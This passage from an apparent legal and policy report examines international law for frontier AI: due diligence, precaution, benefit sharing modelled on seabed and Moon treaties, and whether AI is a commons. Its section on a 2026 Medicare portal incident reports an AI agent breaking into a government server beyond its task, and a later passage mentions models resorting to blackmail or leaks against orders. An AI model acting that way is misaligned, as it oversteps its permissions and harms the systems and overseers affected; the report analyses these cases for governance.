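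EJIL: Talk!'s *A general obligation of due diligence in international law?* argues against such a broad duty. It says that the famous sentence in the *Corfu Channel* judgment came from a case about ships' right of passage, and that the Court never developed it into a general rule. The sentence also forbids states only from *knowingly* allowing harmful acts. A duty to regulate before anyone knows of a particular act would go beyond what the Court said.

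The post also relies on the Court's 2007 judgment in *Bosnia v. Serbia*, on the duty to prevent genocide. The judges said that the content of a duty to prevent varies between legal instruments, and that they were not setting a rule for all of them. If due diligence already applied to everything, it would be hard to explain why states still negotiate duties for specific activities.

The United States said in 2021 that it had not found the state practice and *opinio juris* needed to establish a general duty of due diligence. Argentina, Britain, Israel and New Zealand have taken similar positions. China and Australia have described due diligence in cyberspace without calling it a legal obligation. Neither the United States nor China, the two leading AI powers, has therefore accepted the rule that would matter most for AI, and most other states have said nothing on the question.

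The post warns that a general duty could cover banking crises, journalism, the spread of disease, and products like ChatGPT. A government that thought another had been careless about any of these might claim a right to retaliate. Some of these examples are weaker than others, since foreign journalism may embarrass a government without violating its rights, and due diligence requires only reasonable care. The banking example is harder to dismiss, because the 2008 financial crisis did great damage across borders and states did not generally claim that the United States owed them compensation for regulating its banks badly.

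Some supporters of a duty to act rely on several rules rather than one that covers every activity. Coco and de Souza Dias, in *'Cyber Due Diligence'*, argue for a "patchwork" of protective duties from different parts of international law. According to CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, the African Union similarly accepts the *Corfu Channel* duty but says that due diligence operates alongside other rules. Even the Tallinn Manual, a study by legal experts that supports a binding cyber duty, does not extend that duty to general preventive measures. On this view, a state has to stop a harmful operation it knows about, which is much less than supervising every AI company that might cause one.

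The International Law Commission (ILC) has now taken up the question and appointed the New Zealand lawyer Penelope Ridings to lead the work (*Due diligence in international law*, 2025). In a lecture on the LCIL International Law Centre Podcast, she asked whether the International Court of Justice had allowed for a general duty not to harm other states or had kept due diligence as a standard attached to particular rules. In her first report, in 2026, she acknowledged that the law is unclear. The ILC usually takes years to finish a topic, so negotiators probably won't have an answer soon.

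Some AI disasters would fall under the environmental rule. If an AI agent caused a chemical plant to poison a shared river, the state hosting the agent's developer could hardly defend itself by blaming the software. The ICJ's 1996 opinion also treated human health, including that of future generations, as part of what environmental law protects, so the rule might cover a released pathogen too. It fits stolen data, disrupted hospitals and election interference much less well. The ILC's 2001 articles, for example, would be a poor basis for a claim about a stolen database because they cover only harm with physical causes.

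### The argument from precaution and the right to life

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, take a different route, through human rights. They argue that states already have a legal duty to reduce the risk that AI will cause human extinction. The argument has six premises:

1. AI might cause human extinction, and experts disagree about how likely this is.
2. A general principle of international law says that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible harm.
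3. The principle covers dangerous technologies as well as the environment.
4. It requires states to act and does not merely permit them to.
5. The right to life binds every state and requires it to protect people from foreseeable threats, including threats from private companies.
6. Together with precaution, the right to life covers grave threats of unknown probability.

If all six are true, states must regulate AI development, even though no treaty says so.

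The claim about extinction is the easiest to accept, because it requires only that the danger be plausible. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century. That result shows serious concern, but it doesn't estimate how likely such a catastrophe is. Critics quoted in the article call the danger speculative and the benefits of AI certain. Those criticisms may affect how much a government should do, but they don't show that the risk is zero.

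The legal status of precaution is more doubtful. Many environmental treaties include it, but in 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a general principle or as customary law. In 2011 a chamber of the law of the sea tribunal saw a "trend" towards making it customary law. The ICJ's climate opinion, published a few months after the article, strengthens the argument by making precaution part of due diligence, but only for environmental harm.

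Extending the precautionary principle to technology in general is even harder. Druzin and colleagues point to agreements on chemicals, genetically modified organisms and food safety, and to scholars who see a role for the principle outside environmental law. They also cite Arie Trouwborst, who thinks that in general international law it applies only to the environment. The food safety agreement is weak support because it says that states "may" take provisional measures when the science is incomplete. States also negotiated the wording of each agreement for a particular danger.

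Whether precaution requires states to act depends partly on how one reads the Rio Declaration of 1992, which says that uncertainty "shall not be used as a reason for postponing" cost-effective measures against environmental damage. A government that can't cite uncertainty could still refuse to slow AI because the measures would cost too much or because a rival would take the lead. Some judges have read precaution as a positive duty, while the legal scholar James Crawford described it as a justification for regulating.

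The weaker reading would still be useful to states that want limits. Suppose members of an AI treaty blocked imports of unsafe systems, and the exporting country complained that this broke trade law. In a 2001 dispute over asbestos, the World Trade Organization accepted that a government may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists when it sets health policy. The treaty's members could make a similar argument, though they would still have to satisfy the trade agreement's other conditions.

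Druzin and colleagues want to go further and require AI developers to prove that their products are safe before selling them. They admit that this reading of precaution lacks enough international support. The ICJ rejected it in *Pulp Mills*, saying that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof under the river treaty.

The right to life is a much firmer foundation, because it is both a treaty right and, according to Druzin and colleagues, custom. Customary status matters because China has signed but never ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main treaty that protects the right. The right does not bind companies directly, but governments must protect people from them. In cases about dangerous activities, the European Court of Human Rights has required states to regulate licensing, operation, security and supervision, which is much the same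 as what a licensing system for frontier AI would do.

The cases supporting that duty concerned dangers that officials could identify. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey*, methane exploded at a rubbish tip next to homes about two years after an expert report warned that it could. When police have failed to protect a particular person, the same court asks whether they knew or should have known of a "real and immediate" risk. Nobody can yet give a warning like the one in *Öneryıldız* about an AI system that has not been built.

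Druzin and colleagues reply that a threat does not have to be immediate. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, says that states must respond to "reasonably foreseeable" threats to life, even if nobody dies. It also expressly supports precaution, but in a passage about environmental damage, climate change and unsustainable development. They also cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia*, in which the Committee considered dangers from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead. But the Committee's majority found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders. A government could likewise argue that it still has time to protect people from superintelligence.

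The right to life can also support faster AI development. Druzin and colleagues mention that UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, has encouraged states to use AI to improve health and protect life. A government could argue that slowing AI would delay life-saving treatments. They respond by citing the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who usually criticises precaution but favours a large margin of safety when a catastrophe is possible and nobody can calculate its probability. This is a good policy argument for caution, but a court would still need a legal rule.

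State practice is the most serious problem. There is little sign that any government has restricted frontier training because it thought international law required it. The Council of Europe's convention, the only binding treaty text on AI, exempts most research and development. Druzin and colleagues partly avoid the problem by calling precaution a general principle instead of a custom, since states must recognise a general principle as law but need not practise it consistently. But they have to recognise it in a form that covers AI, and the disagreement over cyberspace suggests many do not.

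Even if the whole argument succeeded, governments would still have a great deal of choice in how to comply. Druzin and colleagues do not say what form regulation should take, and human-rights courts usually let each state choose its own means. The right to life does not imply any particular compute threshold, for example. One government could require licences for large training runs while another asked companies for safety reports, and both might claim to comply.

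A duty to cooperate is more realistic. In 2001 Ireland asked the law of the sea tribunal to stop Britain from opening a nuclear fuel plant. The tribunal declined, but held that "prudence and caution" required the two states to exchange information about the risks. If courts applied the same reasoning to AI, they would probably require governments to assess serious dangers and warn one another long before they required anyone to stop a training run.

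Druzin and colleagues think human-rights bodies are a practical place to test the argument. The best example so far is the 2024 judgment against Switzerland, in which the European Court of Human Rights derived a duty to have an adequate climate policy from general rights. But that court has no jurisdiction over the United States or China, and neither country lets individuals take complaints to the Human Rights Committee. A case in Europe could still affect companies there, and its reasoning might influence judges elsewhere.

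### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents released in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal system without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. It then found a way to make the Medicare portal's server carry out the agent's instructions without an account or password.

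The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and the portal held only aggregated data. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, but OpenAI did not tell Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It emailed a public address for security tips, where officials first saw the message about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office did not learn of it for nine days. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay and that Australia had expressed "extreme concern" about the incident to Sam Altman, according to Cyprus Mail's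 *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Australia does not appear to have accused the United States of breaking international law.

Such an accusation would be hard to sustain. OpenAI is a private company, and its acts do not count as those of the United States unless the government directed or controlled them, and nobody has suggested that it did. Australia would therefore have to show that the US government itself breached a duty.

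The *Corfu Channel* duty probably would not help, since it requires knowledge. Albania must have known about the mines in its waters, but there is no sign that US officials knew about the agent in June. Australia might argue that US officials should have known, because they could have required OpenAI to monitor its agents and report escapes. That argument will be stronger next time, since the US government now knows that OpenAI's agents have broken into outside systems more than once, though this is still knowledge of a general danger rather than of a particular attack.

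Australia's better argument would be that the United States failed to take reasonable preventive measures. OpenAI gave an agent with reduced safeguards access to the open internet, and a careful government might have required tests and containment first. Under the climate opinion's reasoning, Australia would have to prove only that the US government had neglected a risk of serious harm, not that the harm had occurred. But this argument assumes that the environmental rule covers computer intrusions. The United States denies that there is a general duty of this kind, and Australia's own 2020 statement on cyberspace did not clearly claim one.

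There is no agreed test for when a computer intrusion does significant harm. The ILC's commentary on its 2001 articles says the harm must be more than detectable but need not be serious or substantial. Reading file names and leaving a test file on an old statistics server would probably not meet that standard, even counting the cost of the investigation. The risk is easier to call significant, because the same methods might have given access to a system that held patient records or controlled hospital equipment.

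If Australia could establish a breach, it could ask the United States to end the breach, promise better supervision and explain what happened. It might also claim the cost of the investigation, but a tribunal could reduce the sum if Australia's own negligence had contributed to the damage, and might consider the fact that Australian officials failed to detect the intrusion. The ICJ can hear a case only if both states have consented, and the United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s, so in practice Australia would have to negotiate with its most important ally.

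Australian criminal law may offer a more direct route. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told the Cyprus Mail that policymakers should consider enforcing existing laws against computer intrusion before writing new ones. Australia and the United States both belong to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, so Australia could ask the United States for help collecting evidence. Prosecutors would still struggle to prove intent, because OpenAI says it did not intend what the agent did.

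Small changes to the facts could make Australia's position much stronger:

| Change to the facts | Likely effect on Australia's claim |
|---|---|
| The agent shut down hospital computers | The harm would almost certainly be significant |
| US officials knew about the intrusion and did nothing | The *Corfu Channel* duty would be much easier to invoke |
| A US government agency directed the agent | Its acts could count as acts of the United States |
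| A treaty required governments to report such incidents within days | Australia could rely on a written duty |

Negotiators can control only the last of these. Such a treaty, like the incident channel, would depend on domestic reporting rules, since OpenAI waited about a month after documenting the breach to tell Australia.

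## Would disputes over sharing benefits block an AI treaty, as they did for the seabed and the Moon?

General international law gives states without frontier developers few firm rights against dangerous AI, so they have good reason to want a treaty. Many would also expect benefit sharing in return for joining, such as money, access to models or help in building their own. Disputes over benefit sharing kept the main industrial states out of the law of the sea convention for 12 years and helped leave the Moon Agreement with only 17 parties. They could also keep states out of an AI treaty that required companies to hand over technology. But the leading AI states need at least one another's restraint, which gives them more reason to reach an agreement than the states that hoped to mine the seabed had.

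### The common heritage of mankind

On the high seas, whoever catches a fish can usually keep it. The same rule for seabed minerals would have favoured the few countries able to mine several kilometres under water. Storr's *Common Heritage or Commonwealth* describes how Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, called in 1967 for an international system to govern these minerals. In 1970 the General Assembly declared that the seabed beyond national jurisdiction and its resources were "the common heritage of mankind", and that states should exploit them only under a treaty regime.

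Under the common heritage principle, no state may claim the area, an international body manages it, and states use it only for peaceful purposes. They also share the benefits, with special attention to poorer countries. Pelton, Mishra and Vitoloni point out in *Mining the ocean floor vs mining the Moon* that people often confuse common heritage with a global commons, which is an area outside any state's jurisdiction, such as the high seas. Common heritage adds a duty to share what states take from the area.

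No government voted against the 1970 declaration, but it did not settle how much miners would have to share or who would decide.

### The package deal on the oceans

Governments negotiated the law of the sea convention between 1973 and 1982 as a package. Coastal states wanted control over fish and oil up to 200 nautical miles from shore, naval powers wanted free passage through straits, and developing countries wanted a strong authority over the deep seabed. According to Storr's archival research, Australia cared mainly about oil and gas on its continental shelf and treated common heritage as a bargaining tool. It also won some protection for its land-based mining companies against possible competition from seabed metals.

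Part XI of the convention put an International Seabed Authority in charge of mining. A company would have to propose an area large enough for two mines, and the Authority would reserve half of it for developing countries or for the Enterprise, the Authority's own mining company. Member states would lend or guarantee the money for the Enterprise's first mine. Private miners would have to sell the Enterprise their technology on fair commercial terms if it could not buy equivalent technology on the open market. A limit on production would protect countries that mined the same metals on land.

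President Ronald Reagan refused to sign the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea because of Part XI, and Britain's prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, took the same position. The Clinton administration later told the Senate that similar objections had kept out all the other major industrialised nations (US Senate, *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea*, 1994).

The United States lost little by refusing to join the convention. In 1980 Congress had passed a law to let American companies mine in international waters until a treaty was ready. Several allies passed similar laws, and these governments agreed to avoid overlapping claims. The United States also followed the convention's rules on navigation and other traditional uses of the sea, and encouraged other countries to do the same. It could therefore benefit from the part of the package it liked without accepting the part it disliked.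 A package deal works only if states that reject the terms they dislike can't get the benefits anyway.

The expected wealth also failed to appear. Rabitz (2023), in *Mining Beyond National Jurisdiction*, explains that in the 1970s people overestimated how plentiful the minerals were and how easily companies could extract them. Negotiators had spent years deciding how to divide the profits of an industry that did not exist, and interest in mining faded in the 1980s as the technical problems became clear.

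### What changed in 1994

By 1994 enough states had ratified the convention for it to take effect that November, but hardly any of them could mine the seabed or pay much towards the Authority. Governments had held informal talks on Part XI since 1990, and in July 1994 they adopted a new agreement by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions.

The *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (Centre for International Law, 1994) reaffirms that the seabed is the common heritage of mankind and prevails over Part XI wherever the two conflict. It could not enter into force unless at least five developed states that had already invested in seabed exploration joined, which gave those states great influence over whether it took effect.

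| Subject | Convention of 1982 | Agreement of 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Miners must sell it to the Enterprise if it cannot buy it elsewhere | No compulsory transfer; governments and miners help buyers find it on commercial terms |
| Production | Limits to protect mines on land | No such limits |
| The Enterprise | Member states finance its first mine | No duty to finance it; it starts only after a later decision, which the United States and a few allies could block |
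| Decisions | No guaranteed seat for the United States on the Authority's Council | Guaranteed seat if it joins; major contributors must agree on financial decisions |
| Later changes | Three-quarters of the parties could eventually impose new mining rules on the rest | No such power |

Developing countries kept the principle and the reserved areas but lost most of the terms that would have cost the miners money. They had little choice, because the authority would have had no benefits to share if nobody mined.

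Some American critics thought even the revised terms went too far. UNCLOS Debate's *The 1994 Agreement did not resolve serious problems with UNCLOS* objects to the remaining duty to help the Enterprise and developing countries obtain technology. The same site's *U.S. would be obligated to transfer technology under UNCLOS* argues that such duties threaten national security and conflict with American export controls, though it concedes that the United States and its allies could presumably block a harmful proposal. A duty to share AI know-how would face a stronger version of this objection, because Washington is still tightening its controls on AI chips.

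The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never approved it or the convention. The other major industrial states joined. Better terms on sharing therefore persuaded most of the holdouts but not the United States, the most important one, probably because American opponents also disliked giving any international body authority over American companies.

### Seabed mining in 2026

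Commercial seabed mining has still not begun anywhere. The convention has 172 parties, and the Authority has approved 32 exploration contracts since 2001, according to Alberts and Alegría in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*. But the Authority has not finished its rules for extracting minerals. In 2021 Nauru, a small Pacific island state, used a clause that gave the Authority two years to complete them, and it missed the deadline. Its latest annual session also ended without agreement in July 2026, according to blue News' *Deep-sea mining* (2026). More than 45 countries now want a moratorium.

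Governments agreed in principle 56 years ago to share the benefits of seabed mining, but they still have not agreed on how to divide the money. A&O Shearman's *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026) lists benefit sharing among the unresolved issues, along with liability and environmental compensation.

Meanwhile the United States has revived its 1980 law. Donald Trump ordered faster permits in April 2025, and in January 2026 the US ocean agency, NOAA, let companies apply for exploration and mining rights together. A subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, was the first to apply this way and wants to mine 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific, according to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). The firm's subsidiaries in Nauru and Tonga hold contracts from the Authority for parts of that area. The firm expects a decision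 by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

In the part of the Pacific that interests miners most, companies have applied for or received American rights to an area about half as large as the area the Authority has under contract. Some applications cover seabed that the Authority has reserved to benefit developing countries. NOAA told Alberts and Alegría that mining is a freedom of the high seas. The Authority and the European Commission dispute this.

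Leaving the regime also carries risks. Two conservation groups are suing NOAA for withholding documents about the application, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). The Authority is investigating whether contractors have broken their obligations by supporting mining outside its system. A company with a disputed claim may also struggle to borrow money or sell its metal in countries that reject the claim. These risks may deter some investors, but they have not stopped the applications.

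### The Moon Agreement

Negotiators of the 1979 Moon Agreement postponed the question of how to share the benefits of mining. Article 11 declares the Moon and its resources the common heritage of mankind and commits the parties to set up a mining regime when mining "is about to become feasible". That regime must share the benefits fairly, with special consideration for developing countries and for states that helped explore the Moon.

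The Moon Agreement's wording hid a disagreement about the principle of common heritage. According to Storr, a UN committee debated the principle for seven years without agreeing on what it meant. Austria then offered a draft in which the principle "finds its expression" in the agreement's own provisions, so that the seabed talks under way at the same time could not define it. The General Assembly adopted the text without a vote, but the United States and the Soviet Union never signed it.

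The United States supported common heritage for space early in the talks. But it held that a company could own whatever it removed from the Moon, and many developing countries disagreed. The L5 Society, an American group that promoted space settlement, campaigned against the agreement because its members feared that nobody would invest in space mining if a future regime could take the profits. In 2015 Congress gave American companies rights to the resources they extract in space, much as it had for the seabed in 1980.

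The United Nations' *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* listed 17 parties in January 2025. Saudi Arabia had left a year earlier, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement governing the activities of States on the moon*. In *Four key points regarding Saudi Arabia’s withdrawal from the Moon Agreement*, Listner thinks the absence of the United States, Russia and China severely weakened the agreement even after it took effect. Its parties have never set up the mining regime.

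Saudi Arabia announced its withdrawal from the Moon Agreement less than six months after signing the Artemis Accords, according to McGill University's *The Moon Agreement*. The Accords are a non-binding set of American-led principles for space exploration. They accept the extraction of space resources and contain no duty to share the profits. They had 61 signatories by January 2026, according to Payload.

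A dispute over benefits cannot fully explain the Moon Agreement's failure, because most developing countries also stayed out, even though they would have received a share. No lunar mining was expected soon, so few governments had a reason to spend time on ratification. Australia joined in 1986 mainly because its government wanted to look committed to disarmament after relaxing its policy on uranium mining. Australia had almost no space industry, so it gave up nothing by promising to share.

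### Why states that could mine stayed out

In both cases, the states most able to exploit the resource would have borne the cost of obligations to states that could not, and these more capable states were free to act without the treaty. Suppose a state expects to earn *V* by acting alone, and the treaty would take a share *s* of this but provide other advantages worth *g*, such as a secure legal title to a mine. The state gains by joining only if *g* is greater than *sV*.

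In 1982 the United States saw little to gain from joining the Law of the Sea Convention, because it could already use the sea lanes and had an agreement with its allies on mining claims. The seabed still looked valuable, and Part XI of the convention would have taken a large share of the proceeds. The 1994 agreement reduced that share, and most industrial states joined. The Moon Agreement left the share to a later negotiation, which might worry investors more than a high but fixed share would.

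The comparison leaves out domestic politics, so it cannot explain why the Senate has never approved terms that the US government helped write. It also treats a state as one actor, even though mining companies might bear the costs while the navy gets the advantages.

### How AI differs

The common heritage principle has no obvious legal basis in AI. The seabed and the Moon are outside every state's territory, while companies build frontier models in their own data centres, under national law. Supporters of sharing can argue that it is fair because developers trained the models on writing from all over the world and everyone bears the risk, but these arguments do not make a model common property.

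Acting alone is also easier in AI. A mining company needs other countries to respect its claim to a piece of the seabed, but an AI company can train a model at home without their recognition. The profits from AI are also already real, so leading states would know they were giving up something valuable.

The main reason an AI treaty might fare better is that *g* could be larger. The United States did not need China or anyone else to stop mining before it could gain from the seabed. A government worried about a dangerous AI race needs its rival's restraint, which it cannot get by passing a law at home. If that government fears a catastrophe, *g* could be worth far more than a modest share of revenue, but if it thinks the danger is small, *g* shrinks and AI looks much like the seabed.

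Only states that could otherwise build dangerous AI systems can offer not to build them, so the leading states have more reason to share benefits with one another than with the countries that need help most. A few other states have leverage because they make essential chip equipment or have large markets. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article discussed below, notes that middle powers could admit only AI agents that meet agreed standards. A small, poor country has much less to bargain with today, but it would gain leverage if computing requirements fell far enough for it to host a dangerous project, because the leading states would then need its cooperation too.

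The ozone treaties fit this reasoning. Developing countries could have undone the agreement by making CFCs themselves, and richer states paid into a fund to help them comply. Benefit sharing did not block the agreement, partly because the donors needed the compliance they were paying for.

### Which benefits are safe to share?

Some ways of sharing AI also give the recipient the means to build or misuse dangerous systems, whereas a state that receives a tonne of seabed metal cannot use it to open another mine.

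| What a leading state could share | Can it take the benefit back? | Risk of spreading dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | It can stop future payments | Low, although recipients could buy chips with the money |
| Access to a model on the developer's computers | Yes, at any time | Moderate; the developer can refuse requests and watch for misuse |
| Computing power over the internet | Yes, at any time | Moderate; the provider can limit the size of training runs |
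| Chips delivered to the recipient | Hardly, but they become outdated | High without inspections |
| A copy of the model itself | No | High; the recipient can remove its safeguards |
| Know-how for training frontier models | No | Very high; the recipient can build its own |
| Know-how for testing and overseeing AI | No | Low |

Access through the developer's computers is safer than handing over a copy, but it still carries risks. Users can train their own system on the model's answers, and someone may find a way past its safeguards. If the developer has handed over a copy, it cannot correct either problem afterwards.

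Most of the safer benefits are the easiest to withdraw. A leading state can cut off access or stop a payment in a day, but it can't take back a model that another government has copied. Recipients who distrust the leader will therefore want the more dangerous benefits, such as copies of models. Part XI provided for technology transfer partly because a country that owned the equipment would depend less on foreign miners. In AI, such independence would undermine the treaty's limits on development.

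Training in oversight avoids the conflict, since it is both safe and permanent. But it would not satisfy a government that wants new industries or a share of the profits. Chips in monitored data centres on the recipient's territory might be a compromise. The recipient would control the building, and inspectors could check that nobody used the chips for a forbidden training run. The donor would still have to supply new chips every few years.

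### Proposals since 2024

The UN's advisory body on AI recommended a global fund in 2024, and Guterres took up the idea in 2026. The fund would pay for mostly low-risk benefits. No state would have to contribute, so the fund would avoid the American objection to Part XI but may have little money.

Villalobos and Maas's framework convention and MIRI's draft treaty would both try to attract members by reserving benefits, such as market access or AI infrastructure, for states that join. The law of the sea failed to do this with navigation rights. But companies would have to stop selling the same services to outsiders, and would lose customers.

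The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2025 that people and governments around the world should be able to buy shares in the companies that develop advanced AI. Investors would then profit without receiving any technology. This would do little for countries too poor to invest, unless someone gave them shares. The host government would also have to promise not to seize foreigners' shares once they became extremely valuable.

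*Treaty-Following AI* describes another group of proposals, in which leading states promise allies, unaligned countries or even rivals a share of their future gains from AI. Supporters hope this would reduce the incentive to race, since a state that lost would still receive something.

### Can the leaders keep their promise?

Countries that must accept limits first will find it hard to believe a promise of future gains, as in the earlier example of a safety-for-access deal. *Treaty-Following AI* adds that the problem may grow over time, because if the leader pulls far enough ahead in economic and military power, the others will have no way to make it share the gains.

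The seabed gives those states a further reason for doubt. Developing countries accepted a package in 1982, but 12 years later had to accept a much weaker version of the part they valued. Now the United States may license mining in areas reserved for them. It never joined the convention, so it is not breaking a promise it made there, but the effect on the recipients could be the same.

The article proposes building the promise into AI systems. A treaty-following AI agent would carry out its government's instructions unless they breached a particular treaty. Two states might write a treaty that their agents could interpret, then deploy only agents designed to obey it. If a later president ordered such an agent to divert money owed to another country, it would refuse. The article suggests that this could make promises to share benefits "nearly irrevocable". Such agents could also reduce the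 need for intrusive inspections, because states would have less reason to watch what each agent did.

The idea extends an earlier proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues for agents that obey the law in general. Following one treaty is a narrower task, and the agents would have a written text to work from. The article argues that frontier systems can already do some of the necessary legal reasoning.

However, several things would have to go right. The article acknowledges that developers struggle to make AI systems reliably obey any set of constraints. It cites tests in which leading models resorted to blackmail or leaked information, often against direct orders. The break-in at Hugging Face is further evidence that developers cannot yet guarantee what their agents will do.

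Even an agent that perfectly obeyed a treaty by refusing forbidden orders might not deliver the benefits, because its government could simply never tell it to send the money. The article allows for treaties that compel action as well as forbid it, but agents would then need authority over the state's funds. Few parliaments would let a machine spend money against the wishes of an elected government.

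The leading state would also still own the computers, so it could switch the agents off, replace them or give their work to human officials. To prevent this, the recipients would need to inspect which agents the leader was running, which would bring back some of the inspections the idea was meant to avoid. The article covers agents deployed by states and leaves private ones for later, although private companies would earn most of the revenue. Treaty-following AI could one day make cheating harder or more visible, but it is not yet a reason to accept limits in return for a distant reward.

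Some older methods are more practical. The leader could deposit money with a third party before the limits take effect, or supply the benefits in instalments. Recipients could also make their obligations conditional on payment, but this protects only states whose compliance matters to the leader.

### Should sharing come first or wait?

Some people think an AI treaty must share benefits to win wide participation. They can point out that most of the world's states have no frontier developers, and that governments ranked capacity-building first in the consultation before the Global Dialogue. A treaty that offered these states only restrictions would have little appeal. They might then host companies that wanted to escape the limits, or later build dangerous systems themselves. Early sharing would also be better evidence of good faith than another promise.

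The case for leaving benefit sharing until later is that a dispute over money could delay limits that are needed soon. The Law of the Sea Convention took nine years to negotiate and another 12 to take effect. That is far too long for AI, where the computation needed to reach a given capability may fall to a sixth of its previous level each year. In the short term, limits need the agreement of only a few states, and most of the states that might receive benefits are not among them. Nobody knows how large the gains from AI will be or who will earn them, so a detailed formula for sharing them might suit AI as badly as the production limits suited seabed mining.

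The second argument is stronger for a first agreement between the United States and China. The two countries could limit the largest training runs without deciding what each owes to Nauru or Kenya. China might still demand access to chips, but that would be a bargain between two capable states, each able to withhold something the other needed. The first argument becomes stronger as more countries become able to build dangerous systems, and it applies from the start to any treaty meant for all UN members.

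Negotiators could postpone the details of benefit sharing and still settle some terms now. The Moon Agreement left everything open, which made it unattractive to investors. A first AI agreement could include training in oversight and a modest fund, and set a minimum and a maximum for later payments. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested in 2020 that AI companies should promise to share their profits, but only if these became extraordinarily large. A treaty could use a similar trigger, so that companies would owe nothing extra if the boom ended. It should not require the transfer of frontier technology, because that would probably drive away the leading states and would spread the capability the treaty was supposed to limit. Even the modest fund would depend on national budgets, and the US Congress would have to approve any American contribution.

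## Which other obstacles from treaties on shared areas apply to AI?

The talks on the seabed, Antarctica and outer space faced other problems besides money. Some states had already claimed territory, small groups wrote rules that others resented, and some governments did not join. Many of these problems would recur in talks on frontier AI, but some would not, because they arise only when an area has no owner, and AI has owners. Holdouts and bad timing would probably cause the most difficulty.

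### Is AI a commons?

Economists call a good rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if an owner can keep people from using it. *Why Cooperate?* (2009), a review of a book by Scott Barrett, gives the lighthouse as the classic public good, which is neither rival nor excludable. Any number of ships can steer by its light, and nobody can hide the light from a ship that hasn't paid.

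Economists call fish in the open sea a common-pool resource because each boat's catch leaves fewer fish for the others, and it is hard to keep boats out. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin used the example of a pasture open to everyone to explain why people overuse such resources. A herder who adds an animal gets all the profit from it, but all the herders share the damage to the grass, so each keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined.

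| Part of AI | Does one user's use leave less for others? | Can an owner keep users out? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes | Yes |
| A model on the developer's computers | Hardly | Yes |
| A model that anyone can download | No | No |
| Training data | No, although maintaining it takes work | Partly |
| The risk of a worldwide catastrophe | No; one person's exposure does not reduce another's | No; nobody can opt out |

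Chips are ordinary private goods, but a model on the developer's computers is more like a cinema with very many seats. *Beyond Private or Public* (2025) points out that a language model can serve millions of people at almost no extra cost, while its owner can still refuse access. Serving more people at so little extra cost is possible only while there are enough chips, since every answer takes up computing time.

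*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) nevertheless treats data, chips, models, tests and energy as commons. It uses a looser standard, under which a resource qualifies if it deteriorates when people take from it freely or neglect its upkeep. A dataset qualifies because someone has to clean and document it. This standard is useful for data cooperatives and public computing centres, whose members or funders have chosen to share. It is less useful for a frontier company, which has not chosen to share and can exclude everyone else.

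The risk of catastrophe is the aspect of AI that most resembles Hardin's pasture. A country that allows a dangerous training run keeps much of the profit, but people everywhere share the danger. About 96 per cent of the world's people, for example, live outside the United States and have no vote on what American companies build. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) looks at the same problem in terms of protection from a worldwide disaster. Such protection would benefit every country, including those that paid nothing for it, so each has a reason to let others pay.

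Frontier AI is therefore a private product that can create a shared danger. In this respect, a developer is more like the smelter at Trail, whose fumes crossed a border, than a company mining the seabed.

### Tzimas's case for a global commons

In *Artificial Intelligence as Global Commons and the “International Law Supremacy” Principle* (2018), Tzimas argues that the law should treat some AI as a commons anyway. Tzimas expects AI to pass through three legal stages. In the first, which is today's, AI is property. In the second, systems will produce inventions that their programmers neither planned nor caused, and an international treaty would make both the systems and their creations global commons. In the third, a fully autonomous AI might be a legal person.

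The argument is partly about fairness, because a company that owned such inventions would profit from work it had not really done. Tzimas also thinks it would be dangerous to leave this technology to private profit or national self-interest. A further argument is that national law mostly applies to people and things in a particular place, and an AI spread across computer networks might not be in any one country.

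Tzimas concedes that AI can "barely" be described as a space like Antarctica or the high seas, and wants only to borrow the common heritage principle. But nobody had a recognised title to the seabed, whereas making a company's model a commons would take property that the company's government protects. The territorial argument is also weak, because even an AI agent that acts in ten countries within a minute runs on chips in a building that police can enter.

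The common heritage principle also requires that everyone have access to research. That suits oceanography, but it would be reckless to share research that showed people how to build a dangerous AI system.

The paper's suggestion on patents is more practical. Courts have so far declined to give intellectual property rights to non-human inventors, and Tzimas favours allowing no patents on what an AI invents by itself. States could agree to this without taking anyone's model. Companies would probably respond by keeping such inventions secret or naming an employee as the inventor.

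### Claims that already exist

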